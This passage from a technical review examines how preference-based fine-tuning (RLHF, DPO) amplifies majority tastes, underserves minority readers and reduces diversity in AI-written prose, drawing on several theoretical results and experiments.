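The second part is larger for improbable texts, so it tends to spread the model's output across more texts. At the best solution, each text's probability is proportional to e^r. If people split 60–40 between two texts, the model produces them in the same ratio, whatever probabilities the starting model gave them. Xiao and colleagues prove that the only other penalties that achieve this are variants that lead to the same solution.

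The method can fail on ordinary language because it spreads probability over every possible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Even if each has a low reward, together they can outweigh the sensible texts. One small model trained this way stopped producing readable sentences. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the matching term only to texts whose probability under the starting model is above a threshold, and keep an ordinary KL penalty for the rest. This protects a minority taste only if the starting model already writes texts that suit it often enough.

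Slocum and colleagues take a related approach. They point out that the KL penalty does two jobs: it encourages variety, and it keeps the output close to what the starting model would write. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the first job its own strength, α, and leaves β for the second:

odds of A over B = (starting odds)^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF, while α = 1 and β = 0 gives Xiao and colleagues' original matching method. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a model trained on a 60–40 vote for plain prose would write plain prose 49% of the time, even if the starting model wrote ornate prose 99% of the time. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1, because quality fell when they encouraged too much variety.

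### What a reward model learns from readers it can't tell apart

With three or more texts, pooled votes don't always favor the majority. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when the reward model's input omits something that affects people's choices, which they call *hidden context*. This can be the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed, or random error.

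They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model then ranks texts by their *Borda count*, a measure from voting theory that gives the average share of votes a text wins against the other texts. The proof assumes unlimited votes, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, a small penalty on large rewards, and a model that can give any text any reward.

Suppose 60% of readers rank three stories A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. Story A beats each of the others by 60–40. But B wins 40% of votes against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, compared with 60% for A. The reward model therefore scores B highest, and at β = 0.1 a model that started out equally likely to write each story would write B about 95% of the time. The minority's favorite wins because the majority also prefers it to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this known weakness of the Borda count, which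 can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head.

The result also depends on which other texts are in the comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the Borda result to DPO and gives an example with two groups and three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the comparison pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, although nobody's taste has changed, and more data would not fix this.

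Pooling can also favor a compromise that few people want. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The first two groups both rank medium second. Medium summaries win 50.3% of votes against either alternative, so they get the highest reward, even though either long or short summaries would satisfy users more on average.

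The harm from such a narrow win depends on the rest of the training. If a model started out equally likely to write each kind of summary and was trained on the actual vote shares, it would write medium summaries 36% of the time at β = 0.1 and 64% at β = 0.01. If it was trained on majority labels instead, medium summaries would win both comparisons outright, and the model could end up writing only those.

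A vote also doesn't show how much someone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention them less often. This helps the majority a little and hurts the students who need the grants a lot. If the votes split 80–20 against mentioning the grants and β = 0.1, then under the formula the chatbot would mention them in about one in a million answers.

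Averaging how much each group values an answer would account for strength of preference, but Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably recover that average from anonymous votes. Just knowing which pairs of votes came from the same person allows a partial correction. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for collecting preferences among three answers instead of two.

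Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each text. A developer can treat a wide range as a warning that people may disagree about the text, but can't tell from it who would like the text.

### One reward for two groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves an "impossibility result" for training on a single reward model. The proof assumes that readers belong to a fixed number of groups and that the reward model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how many votes each group supplies.

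Suppose 80% of votes come from a group in which 90% prefer plain prose, and 20% come from a group in which only 20% do. The pooled share is 76%, which is 14 points away from the larger group's share and 56 points away from the smaller group's. Chakraborty and colleagues turn this kind of difference into a lower limit on the error in the reward model's weights:

error for a group ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

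Here η is the group's share of the votes, and D is the maximum size of the list of numbers that describes a text. Measured from some other group, ε is how much further away this group's preferences are than those of any third group. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them, so the limit in the example is four times higher for the smaller group.

They then show that a group's *alignment gap* also has a lower limit above zero. This gap is how much better a model trained only for that group would serve it than the shared model does, measured by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty.

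The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, and one group that is clearly furthest from the others. It also assumes that a single Bradley–Terry model can fit the pooled votes exactly. Shirali and colleagues show that this generally isn't possible when groups differ, so the exact limits hold only in special cases. The basic conclusion doesn't depend on these limits, because two groups that want different defaults can't both get their ideal model.

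The theorem is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests, because it only compares the shared model with one made specially for the group. It doesn't show that training made the group worse off, or that the shared model would refuse a request for ornate prose. If two groups have different ideals, any single model, including the one Chakraborty and colleagues propose, will suit at least one of them less well than a model made for that group.

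Their proposal sorts annotators into groups by their votes, fits a reward model to each group, and trains one writing model to improve the result for whichever group is worst off. Shirali and colleagues object that a developer can't tell from votes which group that is. Adding ten points to every reward for one group makes that group look better off without changing any of its predicted choices. Averaging the groups' rewards avoids this problem, since the extra ten points raise every text's average by the same amount. The developer could still use the worst-off rule by choosing a common zero point, such as each group's average reward under the starting model, but couldn't justify that choice from the votes.

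### The case for personal preferences, and the replies

Gârbacea argues that developers should respond to these problems by training models on personal preferences. She calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that it benefits some people and harms nobody, because readers who like ornate prose would get it and everyone else would keep plain prose. She responds to the objection that most users are already satisfied, arguing that they have no personalized model to compare with and that overall satisfaction can hide people who are regularly in the minority.

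She also compares pooled training to making one shoe size for everyone, which fits nobody well. The comparison fits the summary example, where a compromise wins, but not the choice between plain and ornate prose, where 60% of readers get exactly what they want.

The claim that nobody loses depends on how well the system learns each reader's taste. A reader who likes plain prose is worse off if the system wrongly predicts that they prefer ornate prose. In Ryan and colleagues' tests, a single reward model for everyone predicted individual choices better than any of the personalized judges. Gârbacea acknowledges that some preferences change with mood and urgency but considers others, such as communication style, relatively stable. She cites no measurements to support this distinction.

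When the model knows nothing about the reader and writes only one text, the majority's taste is still the best guess. Always writing plain prose suits 60% of readers, while choosing between styles at random in a 60–40 split suits only 52%.

Variety is more useful when readers can choose among several drafts. If a model writes ornate prose 40% of the time, there is an 87% chance that at least one of four drafts will be ornate. That chance falls to 7% if the model writes ornate prose only 1.7% of the time, as the formula predicts for β = 0.1. A developer can keep more variety by raising β or using one of the modified penalties.

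A judge that reports the expected vote share instead of naming a winner also helps, especially when the split is close. At β = 0.1, a reported 51–49 split leads to a 60–40 split in the output, while a single verdict could remove the less popular text almost entirely. But vote shares alone aren't enough in the example where readers split 60–40, because ornate prose still falls to 1.7% of the output.

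The formula also applies to each prompt separately, and readers may vote differently on "write a story" than on "write a story in ornate prose." If 95% of readers agree that an ornate story is the better answer to the second prompt, the same amplification makes the model write ornate prose almost every time. Training could therefore make ornate prose much rarer by default without making it rarer when a user asks for it.

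Gârbacea answers that users shouldn't have to keep writing instructions to get what they like, and that prompts can change a model's surface behavior more easily than its underlying reasoning. The first point is about convenience, and the second seems less serious for prose because much of style is surface behavior.

The problem is more serious if the judge applies its usual taste regardless of the request. If it still prefers the plain story 60–40 when the prompt asks for ornate prose, training at β = 0.1 produces plain stories 98% of the time for that prompt too. Even a judge that follows the request may rank ornate stories by the taste of people who mostly dislike ornate prose. The model could then learn a restrained version of the style that scores well but disappoints the readers who asked for it.

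## What experiments show about minority tastes after training

Each experiment in this section tests only part of how training affects readers with minority tastes. Two measure whether a reward model ranks a smaller group's favorites too low. Most measure whether a trained model's writing has become more uniform by default, and very few look at what the model can still write on request. None starts with real readers of known taste, trains a model on pooled preferences, and then asks those readers how well the model serves them.

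### Low rankings for the smaller group

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues tested their theory on simulated users. GPT-4 played users from two groups with different preferences, and the researchers trained a single reward model on the users' choices. They then varied how many users came from each group.

| Users in group A to group B | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
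| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

The last column weights each group by its size. It isn't in the paper, whose overall figure weights both groups equally. At 10 to 1, the reward model is as accurate for the average user as when the groups were equal, but it is now wrong about group B's preferences more often than it is right. A developer who checked only the overall accuracy would miss this.

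Most of the loss in accuracy for group B has already occurred at a ratio of 2 to 1. Group B still supplies a third of the users at that ratio, but the reward model predicts their preferences no better than a coin flip. The published percentages suggest about 250 test pairs per group, so each percentage has a standard error of about three points, far too small to explain a fall from 70% to 42%.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical, formal ones. An algorithm sorted the preference data into three clusters, and the researchers trained a separate reward model on each. Accuracy on new raters was 67.9%, compared with 46.9% for a single model trained on the pooled data. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9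 to 9.6 points.

The experiment was controlled and small, with 971 choices on 20 prompts, and the pooled model's score was strangely low. It predicted 46.9% of roughly 240 test choices correctly, which is what a model that had learned nothing might score, since guessing gets 50%. The simulated raters followed their group's preference 80–85% of the time, so if every group has a favorite in each pair, a model that always sided with at least two of the three groups would be right about 61% of the time.

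Gopinadh and colleagues also call one group the majority, although each of the three groups has twenty raters. Their experiment therefore doesn't show a majority outvoting a minority, but it does support using separate reward models when groups want incompatible things. They didn't train a writing model, so they measured only how the reward models rank existing answers.

### What the trained models wrote for each group

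Chakraborty and colleagues trained writing models, starting from Tülu 2 7B, a small open model. They had GPT-4 compare the answers from before and after training according to each group's preferences. The table averages the results over three pairs of groups. A figure above 50% means that training made the answers suit that group better.

| Training | Win rate for A | Win rate for B |
|---|---|---|
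| One reward model, 1 to 1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, 2 to 1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward model, 6 to 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Two reward models, training for the worst-served group | 56.6% | 57.2% |

At 10 to 1, group B's win rate was 45–46% in all three pairs of groups. This is weak evidence that training can leave the smaller group worse off than no training at all, which the impossibility theorem didn't show. The test used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, and all three pairs shared those prompts. GPT-4 also supplied both the preferences and the verdicts.

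In the last row, group B does much better and group A does no worse, but the researchers seem to have trained this version on equal numbers of users from each group. It is therefore fairer to compare it with the first row, and group B's gain is then about four points. Sorting users into groups would also be harder if only one in eleven belonged to the smaller group.

An earlier experiment with GPT-2 shows that training can sometimes satisfy a minority without hurting the majority. The larger group, with 80% of the data, liked positive movie reviews of any length, while the smaller group liked short reviews of any sentiment. Training on one reward model produced positive but wordy reviews, while training for the worst-served group produced short, positive ones. One text could satisfy both groups because their tastes were compatible, but no paragraph can satisfy both a reader who wants plain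 prose and one who wants ornate prose.

### Variety at each stage of training

A model that writes for several tastes has to vary its writing, so a fall in variety could be a sign that it no longer serves some of them by default. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured variety in four successive versions of OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter model. The base version had only learned to predict text. The second had also learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The third had then been trained with DPO on chosen and rejected answers, and the fourth had also been rewarded for answers that a program can check (RLVR).

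The researchers cut off 3,353 human stories partway through and had each version continue them five times per cut. Most of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and the rest from writing workshops and a free publishing site. The table gives the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Version | Variation in style across stories (human = 1) | Variation among five continuations of one opening (base = 1) | Unevenness of topic shifts, compared with humans |
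|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.03 | 1 | −8% |
| After SFT | 0.84 | 0.83 | −15% |
| After DPO | 0.49 | 0.37–0.43 | −22% |
| After RLVR | 0.52 | 0.37–0.43 | −22% |

The first two columns suggest different causes for the loss of variation. Variation across stories falls most at SFT, before the model has seen any preference data. Part of that drop may come from the prompts, because the base version received only the story's opening, while the later versions also received an instruction. Variation among continuations of the same opening matters more to someone who asks for several drafts. It falls by about half at DPO, as expected if training on preferences caused the loss.

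Li and colleagues still can't say whether a consensus judge is the cause, because they couldn't separate the effects of the particular data and rewards used at each training stage. They list several possible explanations, including annotators who reward conventional writing. They also cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names and settings in AI stories to preference data.

Training can also reduce variety without leaving less than people want. Conflict appeared in about 47% of the base version's sentences, compared with 20% of human-written sentences, but training overshot and reduced it to about 7.5%. In three other model families, however, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 55–68% in the base models to 33–39% in the final ones, fairly close to the 41% in human *New Yorker* stories.

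### Training for variety, and its price

Several methods try to preserve variety during training. Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning, which rewards variety separately from closeness to the starting model, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, logic and content. They measured quality using a chatbot benchmark judged by GPT-4o-mini, a reward model, and the probability of the answers under the starting model.

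The usual way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes each word choice more random. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than ordinary DPO at higher temperatures, in all nine combinations of a variety measure and a quality measure. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model kept writing about a Dr. Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, it used other names, but its output sometimes broke down into stray words and bits of code. Soft Preference Learning also varied the names and relatives, and its stories stayed mostly readable.

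That version set α, the reward for variety, to twice the KL penalty β of 0.1. According to the formula in the previous section, a 60–40 preference for plain prose then becomes 88–12 in the output, compared with 98–2 under ordinary DPO. Readers would probably notice the extra variety, but a fan of ornate prose would still get far too little of it.

Quality fell as Slocum and colleagues made the answers more varied, though even the most varied ones were rarely nonsense. In mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, while the more varied models did better on hard problems when given many attempts. With 128 attempts at each of the hardest grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10%.

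Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, a separate paper from LiteraryTaste, changed how much each training pair counts. They used stories from r/WritingPrompts, with upvotes as a measure of quality. Each story has a deviation δ, its average distance from the other stories for the same prompt. Training then minimizes

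loss for a pair = δ of the winner × ordinary DPO loss

so the model learns more from an unusual winner than from a typical one. In their tests, the best 8-billion-parameter model was about as varied as the human stories and similar in quality to GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the method made texts 23% more diverse and lowered a quality score based on Reddit votes by 5%. Quality fell further when there were too few stories per prompt, although small changes to the method fixed this.

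The weighting can help a minority taste, but only if stories in that taste sometimes win. Suppose plain stories win 60% of their pairs against ornate ones, and the ornate stories are 1.5 times as far from the rest. The ornate stories' 40% of wins then counts for as much as the plain stories' 60%, and training no longer favors either. But if a consensus judge picks the plain story every time, the ornate story's deviation is never used, however large it is. The method protects unusual stories that the majority likes, but not those that appeal only to a minority.

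*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) also favors unusual winners. Its best version used 35.1% more distinct words than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and its measured quality was higher. For the story title "The Eyes of the World", an ordinary DPO model repeatedly used the words "witness", "global" and "perspective" in its 16 responses.

Stories can differ in wording and still be of the same kind. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that emotional arcs and types of opening became less varied even with training methods meant to preserve diversity. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, also criticize methods that focus on wording and propose training for variety in meaning instead.

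The quality measures, a Reddit-based score, a general reward model and GPT-4o-mini, each rate a story once for all readers. If a model starts writing some stories for readers with unusual tastes, the change may show up as a loss of quality. A 5% drop could therefore mean that some stories got worse, that some now suit a minority, or both. Finding out which would require asking readers who like such stories.

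### Similar answers from different models

Switching to another company's model might not help a dissatisfied reader if all models write alike. Jiang and colleagues call this similarity the "Artificial Hivemind". They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. To measure similarity, they converted each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. Unrelated answers score about 0.1, and identical ones score 1.

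When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed two groups on a plot, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

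Min-p, a way of choosing words that supposedly adds variety, left 61.2% of pairs of answers with a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues concluded from this that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) quote this conclusion in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and dispute it, along with two other parts of the evidence.

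Schaeffer and colleagues first question the two groups of metaphors. The plot reduces embeddings with more than a thousand dimensions to two, which captured only 25–41% of the variation in the new data. They then had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones, which corrects the earlier description but hardly makes the models look more original. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it is a poor example of a typical topic.

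The second objection is that the baseline is too low. Two answers about different things score about 0.1, so any two answers on the same topic look very similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues reported 61.2%, which is still two to three times as high, so some convergence remains after the stricter comparison.

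Neither team compared the models with people answering the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with crowd workers, but suspected that most of them had submitted AI-generated answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a large human sample might be repetitive too.

Their third objection is that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other ways to add variety without retraining. Min-p may not increase variety, since a reanalysis of its creators' human tests found no advantage. Another version of Jiang and colleagues' paper, apparently a revision, more cautiously describes the unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale, and training as one part of a broader solution.

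### What models can still write on request

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested prompting by giving 15 models five reworded requests for metaphors on twelve topics. The request that increased variety the most told the model it was a poet known for startling images. It raised the effective rank, roughly the number of independent ways the answers differ, from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models together.

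The gain in the variety of ideas was much less clear. Among the answers that could be sorted by idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings, but far more answers could not be sorted. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The researchers also didn't establish whether the new metaphors were any good.

These results count against the strongest version of the claim, that the model can produce only the majority's favorite even when asked for something else. Still, asking for originality is different from asking for a particular taste. A reader who wants long, ornate sentences doesn't necessarily want a surprising metaphor, and a model that can surprise readers may still be unable to write the prose this reader likes.

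Li and colleagues' experiment comes closer, because the opening of a story is a kind of request. A reader who supplies the first half of a literary story presumably wants the second half to match. Human *New Yorker* stories were far from the other two collections in style, with a distance of up to 0.61 on the researchers' measure. The final OLMo model continued stories from all three collections in nearly the same style, with a largest distance of 0.01.

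That looks like a serious loss in what the model can write on request, but the comparison is only between the final model and human authors. The base version may already have lost some of the difference, so training may not have caused all of the loss. The model also received no description of the style to follow. An explicit instruction might have worked better, as it often does with chatbots.

### Similar texts and dissatisfied readers

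Models can give similar answers even if a judge didn't cause the similarity, because they learn from overlapping collections of text and developers often train them on answers from other models. Jiang and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they mention shared data and synthetic data as possibilities. To isolate a judge's effect, researchers would have to train copies of the same model that differ only in whose preferences they learn from.

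Similarity among a model's outputs also doesn't show that any reader lost out. A model could write fifty plain stories on fifty different subjects and score well on variety, while a reader who likes ornate prose finds nothing to enjoy. Another model could write one plain story and one ornate story, then repeat them with small changes. Its output would look very repetitive, but a reader of either taste who wants one story could find something to like.

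Researchers could test directly how training affects readers with minority tastes. They would first ask people to choose between plain and ornate stories, and repeat some of the pairs later to find readers whose taste is stable. Next, they would train one copy of a model on majority labels and another on the actual vote shares, and keep the original model for comparison. Each reader would then compare stories from the three models without knowing which model wrote them. In the first round, the prompts would give no instructions about style, to measure how much less the trained models' default writing suits these readers. In the second, the prompts would describe the reader's own taste, to measure how much of the models' ability to write for that taste is lost even when they are asked to.

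The study wouldn't need a huge budget. If minority readers chose the trained model's stories 45% of the time, as the simulated group B did at 10 to 1, about 400 comparisons would put that result two standard errors below an even split. Forty readers could make ten comparisons each, though the study would need somewhat more than that because choices by the same reader tend to be alike.
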